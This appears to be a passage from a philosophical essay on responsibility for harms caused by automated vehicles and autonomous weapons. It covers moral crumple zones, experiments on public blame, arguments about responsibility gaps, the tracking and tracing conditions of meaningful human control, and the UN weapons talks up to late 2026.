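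The operators controlled the cooling water but lacked the knowledge to do so well, partly because the panel misled them. Elish's definition mentions only limited control, but blaming operators can be just as unfair when a display gives them false information as when a control does not work.

The idea is also limited because an operator, unlike a metal crumple zone, may have done something wrong. Elish's examples also include Vasquez, and there is good reason to think she bears some responsibility for the crash in Tempe. Calling her a moral crumple zone is accurate only if it means that she took more than her share of the blame, or that Uber took less than its share. Showing this requires evidence about what she and Uber could each have known and done, because being the person nearest to an accident doesn't establish whether an operator was at fault.

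### Experiments on blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examines how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. In the first study, each car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup steers into the pedestrian by mistake. In the other, the main driver is on course to hit the pedestrian and the backup fails to step in, so both make a mistake.

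The 786 participants, all US residents, rated each driver on two 100-point scales, one for blame and one for having caused the death. The table shows the averages of the two ratings, from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| Main driver | Backup driver | Both err: main driver's rating | Both err: backup's rating | Only backup errs: main driver's rating | Only backup errs: backup's rating |
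|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 | 21 | 84 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 | 16 | 87 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 | 22 | 81 |

When only the backup made a mistake, participants judged a machine about as harshly as a human. When both drivers made a mistake, they judged a machine more leniently if it shared the car with a human than with another machine. Their judgment of a human driver, however, hardly depended on who the partner was. This fits Elish's idea that a nearby human protects the technology, but not the idea that the human absorbs the blame the machine avoids.

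The size of the effect is uncertain. In the first two studies, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine when both had erred. In three further studies the difference was 3.6, 10.7 and 2.6 points, and the smallest came from the largest sample, 2,000 people. Awad and Levine's team fears that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when driver and car both fail, and suggests that national safety rules may be needed to correct this. The evidence for that fear is much weaker if the difference is closer to 2.6 points than to 17.

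Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people blame a driver less when they think she was less able to prevent a crash. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story. A car drives itself for a long time without trouble, then reaches a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. She fails to do so, and the car crashes. In one version she has been watching the road. In the other four she has been distracted for a shorter or longer time, either because she chose to use the entertainment system or because her mind wandered.

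Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale than an undistracted driver's, and the less aware they thought she was, the less able they thought she was to take control. Yet her perceived ability had no significant effect on how responsible they held her, and neither did the cause of the distraction. In every version of the scenario, they held the driver mainly responsible. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below hers and the manufacturer's about 56 points below.

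Beckers and colleagues consider this a mismatch because they think a driver's responsibility should not exceed her ability to control the car. But derivative responsibility can justify some of the participants' judgements. A driver who spends several minutes reading the news is to blame for being unable to react, so her inability is a poor excuse. This reasoning is weaker for a driver whose mind wandered, and it doesn't apply to one who watched the road but had too little time to react.

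The participants may also have been answering a different question, because the researchers asked how "responsible" each party was and deliberately left the word open to its legal, causal, moral and role senses. Many explained their ratings by citing the duties of the driver's role, saying that she was supposed to supervise the car, had chosen to use it, or should have known what the manual required. Most participants also had little experience with such cars (137 never drove one and 64 rarely did).

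### Why public blame is weak evidence

If people blame a driver equally whether or not they think she could have prevented the crash, their blame cannot be good evidence that she could have prevented it. In Awad and Levine's second study, participants gave even the human in a fully automated car an average rating of 33, although the machine did all the driving.

The public also lacks the facts needed to settle the matter. A newspaper reader who learns that Ana was on duty when a vehicle hit someone doesn't know when the first warning appeared, whether her stop command worked or how many other alarms were sounding. However many readers agree that she is to blame, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence in the log. Ana's feeling of guilt is no better as evidence, since people can feel responsible for a crash they could not have prevented.

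Public blame is still worth studying because it reveals what people expect of someone in a role and can influence juries and legislators. An employer that advertises human supervision of every vehicle encourages the public to expect a great deal of the supervisor. If the employer then gives the supervisor no real power, it has helped to create the misplaced blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

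Sometimes there may be no right person to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn create this problem. If an ordinary machine fails even though its operator followed the manual, we can hold the manufacturer responsible. But a learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what it will do.

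Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers did not intend this and may have warned the army that the aircraft could behave unexpectedly. The commanding officer did not choose the target. It seems unfair to blame either of them for a decision the machine made, and pointless to blame the machine. Combined, and with one unstated step added, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

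1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what led to it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning machine can cause harm that no individual designer, owner or user was able to foresee and control.
3. If no individual is responsible for that harm, no group of people is responsible for it either.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it is not a moral agent. Sparrow adds that nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
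5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.
6. This is a serious moral problem. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths of people who should not have been attacked.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he concluded that society would have to face the responsibility gap. Few critics of the argument for this gap dispute that today's machines are not responsible, but critics have attacked each of its other premises.

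#### Accepting the risk

Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a lethal autonomous weapon are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results if they knew or should have known that its effects were unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Fischer and Tognazzini's reply to Vargas supports this view, since a commander can foresee that the weapon may kill civilians without foreseeing which ones.

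Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can reply that a person may knowingly take a risk without acting wrongly. Suppose a commander tests a weapon thoroughly, limits it to an area that civilians have left, and has good reason to believe that any alternative would kill more people. If the weapon then kills a civilian in a way nobody anticipated, it would be harsh to blame her for the death, because the risk she knowingly took was justified. Miller's argument therefore rules out a gap when someone deploys a machine recklessly or negligently, but not when everyone has taken proper care.

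#### Sharing responsibility

Many accidents result from several people's failures, none of which would have been enough alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "many hands" and illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, poor interface design and a weak response to accident reports. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any one person. Some people were still responsible, because many of those involved could have acted differently.

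Miller explains how a group can be responsible without being a person in its own right. In a *joint action*, each person does her part believing that together they will achieve an end they share. Each is then responsible for the outcome jointly with the others. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies video of him and confirms it, the commander gives the order and an operator fires. They are all jointly responsible for killing him, although only the operator fired.

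Joint responsibility works best for people who cooperate as closely as a drone crew. A programmer who wrote Ana's braking software three years ago, the manager who set her workload and Ana herself share an end only in the loose sense that they all help to run a delivery service. Joint responsibility also cannot turn several blameless contributions into a blameworthy one. Miller also argues that institutions can create new responsibilities by redesigning roles. If nobody's job includes checking how the software has changed since its last test, an employer can make it someone's job. That may prevent a responsibility gap after a future accident, but it cannot make anyone blameworthy for an accident that has already happened.

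#### Responsibility without outcomes

Demirtas challenges the argument's starting point by defending *responsibility internalism*, the view that moral responsibility depends only on factors internal to a person, such as her decisions and beliefs. On this view, nobody is ever responsible for the actual consequences of their actions. Those consequences include the harm that a learning machine causes, but also where an arrow lands, so the responsibility gap is neither new nor specific to AI.

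Demirtas supports this with a case in which you switch on the light in your room and, without your knowing it, the switch also starts a torture machine next door. You are clearly not to blame for the torture, so a person cannot be responsible for *all* the consequences of her acts. If we answer that she is responsible only for the consequences she expected or should have expected, then her responsibility depends on those expectations, which can be the same whether or not the harm occurs. He thinks that people who require a consequence to be both expected and actual are insisting, without argument, that actual outcomes matter.

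A defender of the gap can reply that this requirement is just what it means to be responsible *for* a harm, because nobody can be responsible for a death that did not happen. The outcome may still have no effect on how much blame a person deserves. Michael Zimmerman, for example, holds that luck can change how many things a person is responsible for but not how responsible she is. Two equally reckless operators would then deserve equal blame, even if only one was to blame for a death. This view keeps most of internalism's appeal and leaves Matthias's question open.

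#### A gap that does no harm

It may not matter if nobody is responsible for a harm. Demirtas considers a soldier who deploys a drone that mistakes a civilian for a threat and kills him. If she took every reasonable precaution, the death is a tragic accident like many others. If she skipped the inspections, we can punish her for deploying the drone, even though in Demirtas's view she is not responsible for the death itself. She may also owe the victim's family something. People often have to make amends for things that were not their fault, such as taking someone else's property by mistake or their dog biting a neighbour.

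Refusing to use a machine because of a responsibility gap could also lead to deaths. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) assume that autonomous vehicles will crash less often and less severely than cars with average drivers, since otherwise nobody should introduce them. If this assumption is right, banning the vehicles so that there is always a driver to blame would mean accepting more deaths.

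*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) still gives several reasons for taking gaps seriously. People who have no clear responsibility may be less able and less motivated to prevent harm. Victims may have a legitimate grievance when nobody answers for what happened to them, and the public may lose trust in the technology. These reasons don't apply equally to every gap. Nobody can learn a lesson from a freak accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. But if a company divides the work so that nobody knows enough to be blamed, its own decisions created the gap, and everyone involved loses a reason to be careful.

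### Four gaps and what a supervisor can do about them

The dispute is easier to settle if we ask which kind of responsibility is missing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and the 2022 paper adopts their classification. The examples in the table apply these gaps to Ana and assume that a city runs her delivery service.

| Gap | What is missing | What Ana could do |
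|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who can fairly be blamed for the harm | Be a fair target of blame, if she had the power, time and knowledge to prevent it |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain to others the behaviour of a system they are part of | Tell the injured man what she saw, what she did and why |
| Public accountability | Officials who can understand and explain, to a body such as a council, a system they are responsible for | Supply accurate records to the official who has to answer |
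| Active responsibility | People who are able to meet their obligations concerning the system | Test her commands, report faults, intervene and refuse to start an unsafe shift |

Ana can do the most about active responsibility, because it concerns her conduct before anything goes wrong. She needs to know her duties and have the means to carry them out. But however vigilant she is, she cannot fulfil other people's duties, such as an engineer's duty to test the vehicles in low sun.

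Ana can close part of the gap in moral accountability by explaining her own decisions and, as far as she knows them, the limits of the vehicles. But she needs an engineer to explain to the injured man why the software mistook him for a bag. She can do little about the gap in public accountability, because the city official who bought the system has to explain that choice to the council himself.

Responsibility gaps have several causes, including the large number of people involved, systems that learn from data, software that is hard to understand, the transfer of public tasks to private companies, and people's ignorance of their own obligations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise remedies that address only one cause, such as making software easier to explain or giving AI systems legal personhood. They favour meaningful human control because it is more comprehensive.

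If an employer tries to close the culpability gap by appointing a supervisor whose contract makes her responsible for every accident, the supervisor becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for any accident she could not have prevented.

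## Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* over a machine is the kind of control that lets others hold people responsible for what the machine does. Naming a supervisor in a contract does not give her this control. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. In papers from 2014 and 2015, the British campaign group Article 36 set out the underlying principle that people must remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them, even when computers carry out much of the work.

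Three worries about autonomous weapons led to the principle of meaningful human control. Machines might be unable to tell civilians from combatants, or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Some critics, including the Holy See, thought it wrong to let any machine decide who dies, however well it performed. Others feared a responsibility gap. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but it gave engineers and lawmakers little guidance because nobody had worked out in detail what makes control meaningful.

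### Why presence is not enough

A person can be in the loop without controlling anything that matters. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The weapon would not fire without her, but she has no information she could use to decide when not to press the button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person may influence one part of a process but not another that matters more morally. For example, an operator may choose when to attack but have no influence on the choice of target. Even someone with plenty of influence may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

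A law that made such an operator responsible anyway would be unfair to her and hard for courts to enforce, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

### From one mind to people and machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their account on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. A person has guidance control over an act when it comes from a decision process that is her own and responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza mainly have in mind a process inside one person's head, but some philosophers of mind think that tools and surroundings can be part of how a person thinks and decides. If so, the process that leads to a missile launch may include a commander's deliberation, her staff's advice, the sensors, the targeting software and the screen that displays its results.

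We can then ask Fischer and Ravizza's two questions about the whole arrangement. The *tracking condition* comes from the first question, whether the arrangement responds to reasons. The *tracing condition* comes from the second, whether it belongs to someone, in the sense that she understands it and accepts that others may judge her for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control.

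Fischer and Ravizza's theory suits this purpose because it does not base responsibility on a special human power to escape ordinary causes, so giving part of a decision to a machine does not automatically end human responsibility. But extending the theory to a process that includes software makes ownership less obvious than it is for a process in one person's head, because several people may each contribute and their reasons may conflict.

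### The tracking condition

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which he developed because a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a tennis fan watching Roger Federer play Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While she makes coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge.

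For Nozick, a person knows something only if four conditions hold:

1. It is true.
2. She believes it.
3. If it were false, she would not believe it.
4. If it were true, she would believe it.

The fan fails the third condition, because she would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. The last two conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances. A belief that meets them follows the facts, as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature.

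A commander may rely on a sensor system to tell her whether children are near a target. The system should be one that would report children if any were there, and only then. One correct report does not show that it would, because a broken sensor that always reports an empty street is right whenever the street is empty.

A system under meaningful human control must also respond to people's moral reasons, a requirement called the tracking condition. If a commander would call off an attack because children are present, the weapon must hold its fire when they appear. It fails the condition if it cannot detect the children, or if it detects them and attacks anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that people can demonstrate and verify this responsiveness, however many layers of software separate a human being from the final effect.

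#### The classifier that recognised snow

A system can give good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from machine learning, in which a program learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classifies new photographs correctly, but it uses only the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to label any animal in snow a wolf.

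| Photograph | Program's label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No |

The husky in snow shows that the program would report a wolf where there is none, which corresponds to a failure of Nozick's third condition. The wolf on grass shows that it would miss a real wolf, which corresponds to a failure of the fourth. If 97 of 100 test photographs show wolves in snow or huskies on grass, the program scores 97%. If the test contains equal numbers of all four kinds, it scores 50%, no better than chance.

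Testers who draw their photographs from the same collection as the training pictures may therefore never discover the problem. They have to test pictures that separate features which usually occur together, such as pictures of huskies in snow. Automated vehicles need the same kind of testing. Uber's software in the Tempe crash made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although a car has just as much reason to brake for them there. Tests at crosswalks would not have revealed this fault, however many the car passed.

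Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane where it never meets them. What a system must respond to also depends on its job. A delivery vehicle does not have to follow the laws of war, and a robot that cares for patients should be more sensitive to signs of distress than one that serves shop customers.

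### The tracing condition

Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of ownership prevents people from disowning a decision process that they chose to rely on. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result. For an automated system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in its design or use meets two conditions:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
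- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise her for those effects because of her role.

The name "tracing" recalls the drunk driver, whose responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Responsibility for what an automated system does can trace back to someone other than its operator, such as an engineer who designed it years earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system whose actions trace back to nobody to a person under psychological manipulation, whose conduct responds to reasons that are not her own.

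The first condition is hard for a military commander to meet. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. She would have to consider how accurate and powerful it is compared with weapons that people operate, whether civilians are nearby, and whether it can comply with the law in that particular place. She would also have to consider how much supervision the mission needs, whether her staff could switch the drone off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained the people monitoring it are. Ordering her to consider these questions does not give her the expertise to answer them, so commanders need training in what the weapon can and cannot do.

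The second condition can fail even when everyone understands the technology. People who rely heavily on computers may come to feel less responsible for the decisions they make with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it matters that people recognise their responsibility, because someone who knows that a system's behaviour will be attributed to her has a reason to prevent harm. Tracing can therefore help prevent accidents as well as identify who is to blame for them.

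### A deliberate unlawful attack

Suppose a commander knows that her weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. She sends it into a town anyway to gain a military advantage, and it kills many civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this attack meets both conditions. The weapon does not respond to important moral reasons, but it does respond to the commander's reasons and to the features of the town that matter to her plan. She also understands what the weapon does and why others will condemn her for using it.

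A commander who chooses a weapon knowing that it cannot recognise civilians can still have meaningful human control over the attack. This makes sense if we use the concept to judge whether people can be responsible, though it seems wrong if we take it to mean that a weapon is safe or its use acceptable. If the attack counted as outside human control, the commander could use the weapon's inability to recognise civilians as an excuse. Meaningful human control is therefore compatible with a war crime, and a government that wants to prevent such attacks needs rules about targets as well as control.

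### When knowledge and responsibility are in different places

Control can also fail when nobody intends any harm. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know that it sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks. They do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will decide where it is safe to use. The commanders accept that this decision is theirs, but they believe the weapon can recognise tractors because they have not been trained properly. The weapon then destroys a tractor and kills the farmer.

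The organisation as a whole has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires, but no individual has both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control and that a responsibility gap exists. The same could happen in Ana's company if the engineers know that low sun blinds the cameras, but Ana, who accepts responsibility for the vehicles, believes the cameras work well at all hours.

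Whether this has to be a gap depends on how we read "in a position to understand". If the commanders could have learned about the tractors from a two-page summary, they may have been in a position to understand the weapon's limits, and so may meet the condition. They were not in that position if the programmers hid the problem in a technical file that no commander could follow. In that case the programmers might still be to blame for failing to give a clear warning, since they could foresee that someone would use the weapon near farms. A failure of the tracing condition is therefore a strong sign that an organisation has distributed its duties badly, but it does not prove that no one is to blame.

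The remedy is fairly simple in this case. The army can train the commanders, or it can make a named programmer responsible for telling them about known faults and checking that they have understood. Adding another operator who knows as little as the commanders would not help.

### Which reasons the system should track

Critics object that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because "reason" has two meanings. A *motivating reason* is what leads someone to act, such as the belief that a street is empty. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against the action. If Ana sends a vehicle down a street she believes is empty, but it is crowded with people at a street party, her motivating reason favours the route, while the crowd is a normative reason against it. An engineer has to know which kind of reason the vehicle should track.

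Work that applies the account to engineering often describes reasons as intentions or plans, which suggests motivating reasons. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange a driver's reasons on a scale. Her immediate intention to steer right is at one end, and her plan to go home and her wish to be rested for work tomorrow are further along. The scale is useful because a car can respond to the immediate intention while defeating the more distant aims. But the driver can be mistaken at any point on the scale. For example, a car that tracked only her intention to turn right would steer into a cyclist she had not seen.

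The critics argue that the system should track normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires this. A person acting under hypnosis or from addiction also acts on motivating reasons, but he lacks control because he cannot respond to good reasons to do something else.

This reading seems to conflict with the verdict on the unlawful attack. The civilians' lives were a normative reason against attacking the town, and the weapon did not respond to it. A defender of the account can reply that the weapon is only part of the process. The commander could have recognised this reason and kept the weapon on the ground, so the process that includes her could have responded to it, even though it did not that day. Fischer and Ravizza treat a person who understands that she should not steal and steals anyway in the same way.

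#### Whose reasons they are

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open which humans' reasons a system should track. For example, a vehicle may rightly track the reasons of the legislators who set the speed limit rather than its passenger's wish to drive faster. Whose reasons are relevant is a moral question, and people who agree on every technical detail may still answer it differently.

The critics see a further problem with using tracking to help identify the responsible person. According to many consequentialist theories, moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning they are the same for everyone. The fact that a pedestrian will suffer gives Ana, her manager and the engineer the same reason to prevent the accident. A vehicle that tracks Ana's reason therefore tracks the others' reasons too, so tracking cannot single her out. The critics infer that anyone who uses tracking this way has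 to reject such theories and accept that some reasons belong to particular people.

One reply is that people have different duties even if the reasons behind them are the same. Everyone has reason to want the pedestrian safe, but Ana has the stop command and the engineer has access to the braking software. We could use tracking to establish whether the system is under human control, then tracing and each person's duties to establish who is responsible. This avoids the conflict with consequentialism, but it makes tracking less informative about individual responsibility.

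### How much responsiveness is enough

No system responds to every relevant reason in every situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for a particular purpose, but do not give a figure.

Fischer and Ravizza's own standard is of little help because it rests on the claim that a process which can react to one reason can react to any. This is doubtful even for people, as Mele's case of the man with agoraphobia shows, and clearly false for software. A vehicle that brakes for an adult in daylight may be unable to brake for a child at dusk, just as the program that recognised wolves in snow could not recognise them on grass.

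A single percentage would not work as the threshold. Suppose a vehicle fails to respond to one in every 1,000 people who step into its path. We would expect a failure about every nineteen years in a closed yard where this happens once a week, but every two days in a city fleet where it happens 500 times a day. The threshold has to account for how often the situation arises and how serious a failure would be. It should also cover unusual situations separately, because good performance in common ones could otherwise hide failures there.

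The lack of a universal figure is not a decisive objection, because we also expect more care from a surgeon than from someone pouring tea. But without such a figure, a manufacturer cannot settle the matter by declaring that its product meets the tracking condition. It has to state which reasons the product responds to, in which conditions, and how often it fails, so that others can dispute whether this is enough.

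### Control without a capable supervisor

A more serious objection for anyone concerned with supervisors is that a system can meet both conditions even if its supervisor lacks every capacity needed for responsibility. The system can meet the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers or legislators, and the tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who need not be the supervisor. Suppose Ana's vehicles respond reliably to people in the road, and their chief engineer understands them and accepts responsibility for what they do. The fleet can then be under meaningful human control even if Ana is asleep and her stop button does not work.

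Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not regard this as a mistake in the theory. They argue that a person can control an event without being close to it in space or time. For example, a well-designed lift is under human control although nobody supervises each journey. They also say designers should ensure that everyone involved is able and motivated to do their own tasks. Ana's employer would violate this guideline if it relied on her to prevent accidents. Researchers have since derived four design properties from the two conditions, one of which is that each person's responsibility should match her ability and authority.

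The reply is convincing as a defence of the theory, but it leaves the definition open to misuse. An employer could show that its fleet is under meaningful human control and then blame Ana for a crash, as if the engineer's control were hers. To prevent this, anyone who claims that a system is under meaningful human control should specify who controls it and which outcomes they control. The engineer may control how the vehicles brake and a manager may control which streets they use, while Ana may control nothing.

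### When a person has to decide

If control does not require closeness in time, it is unclear when the last human decision before an attack should come. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell insist on a "near-time decision", in which an operator decides on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can provide enough control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Commanders who follow these procedures properly will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, responsibility for the result traces back to their decision.

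In Baum and Laux's terms, Roorda's commander is an anticipatory supervisor. Devitt's advance control directives would also let weapons operate without live supervision. Elke Schwarz is more pessimistic and claims that such systems erode moral agency itself.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any enemy tank on a certain road during the next two hours. After forty minutes, one tank's crew climbs out and surrenders.

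| Position | When a person has to decide | What this means for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro and O'Connell | Shortly before each attack | An operator can spare them if she sees the surrender and has time to react |
| Roorda | Before launch, when the commander chooses the weapon, the targets and the area | The drone spares them only if its software recognises a surrender; otherwise the commander answers for sending it |
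| Schwarz | Timing alone does not secure control | A person may see the surrender and yet have become less able to weigh it as a moral reason |

The example favours a near-time decision because the commander could not know who would surrender. The advantage shrinks if she limits the mission to two minutes on a road she can see is free of civilians, since less can then change after her decision. It may disappear against an incoming missile, which is a single, recognisable target and leaves no time for deliberation. So the number of minutes between the last human decision and the attack matters less than how many morally relevant facts could change in that time without the weapon responding to them.

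A person who decides just before a system acts may still lack control. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and a display that showed an incoming missile. More recently, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that the American military used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. A single officer reviewing all of them without breaks would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work could have spent about fourteen minutes on each, which might be enough for a real check if they had evidence other than the chatbot's output.

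Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that direct control at the moment of attack is unnecessary, but they disagree with his assumption that current procedures are adequate, because commanders who follow them may still not understand the weapon. They agree with Asaro that the robots of the time could not tell civilians from fighters well enough to start attacks on their own in a complicated environment. They think a highly autonomous weapon could be under meaningful human control in the future if its technology, its users' training and the limits on its use improved enough.

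If Schwarz's claim were true, it would undermine both Asaro's and Roorda's positions. Someone who has lost the ability to recognise moral reasons cannot exercise meaningful control, whether she decides two hours or two seconds before an attack. There is evidence that automation can weaken attention, skill and the sense of agency, but none of the experiments on these effects showed that people had stopped understanding why they should not harm others. A tired operator who misses a surrender may still be able to recognise surrender as a reason not to attack.

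The claim is easier to accept if Vargas is right that moral capacities depend on a person's setting. At home, an operator might be fully able to weigh a stranger's life, but less able to do so at a console that shows people as coloured symbols and requires a decision every minute. Researchers could test this by giving the same operators the same moral choices in both settings. If they judged better away from the console, changing the display and the pace of work would be more promising than only moving the decision to another time.

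### The weapons talks and their criteria

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. According to Associated Press' *Group*, experts at the talks agreed in 2018 on a possible guiding principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because machines cannot be accountable. The principle states the aim of meaningful human control but gives no way to tell whether a particular weapon achieves it.

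The experts have since tried to be more specific. The draft in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the necessary control to vary with the circumstances. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a final report by consensus. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript, the report requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict and specifies how people are to exercise them. It also covers accountability and measures to reduce risk. These depend on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. That requirement is close to the first half of the tracing condition.

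In another of the report's United Nations transcripts, the chair explains that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of the purpose its designers had in mind. He adds that military personnel who pick out a particular formation have determined the targets themselves, but if they name only a class of targets and the weapon determines which members to attack, it can still count as autonomous. An order to attack "those six tanks" therefore differs from an order to attack "any tank in the valley", even if the same person gives both and the weapon hits the same six tanks.

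Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) criticises the removal of references to other criteria from the negotiated text, namely predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes the removal to pressure from states including Russia and the United States. According to IANS, again citing The Washington Post, the two countries also had a provision removed that would have had people review targets identified by AI before an attack. That provision would have come close to what Asaro demands. The text still requires human control, but without predictability and reliability it is harder to check whether a weapon tracks the right reasons, and without traceability it is harder to establish who was responsible for an attack.

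Some governments also interpret the remaining requirement narrowly. Turkey stated that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. That leaves room for limits set before launch, as Roorda proposes. Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, two armies could use the same weapon in very different ways and both claim to meet the requirement.

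The next question was whether to turn the experts' work into a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that more than 120 countries supported negotiations on one by May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules ahead of the convention's review conference in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, also proposed starting negotiations. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

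On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal status. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insists that a binding treaty is "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

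Like Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement to a binding treaty, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian news report based on coverage in The Guardian. Some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was sufficient, while more than 100 states wanted new law because they believed these weapons raise new problems. For now, armies can apply their own standards within existing law. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, for example, requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, and President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026.

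## Designing a supervisory role

A government that requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement still has to decide what the operator must be able to see, understand and do. An employer who relies on Ana to prevent accidents faces the same problem on a smaller scale. He can start with the capacities that responsibility requires and design the job so that she has them when she needs them.

### When supervision is effective

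Sterz and colleagues hold that the main purpose of supervision is to reduce risk. On their definition, a supervisor is effective if and only if she has causal power over the risk, epistemic access to her situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Her intentions are fitting if she means to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other considerations, such as the interests of the system's users.

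Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by causal power, epistemic access and self-control alone. It follows that a supervisor is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If this is right, changes to a job that protect the public also make it fair to blame the person who does it. The conditions come in degrees, and they leave open how much of each a particular job needs.

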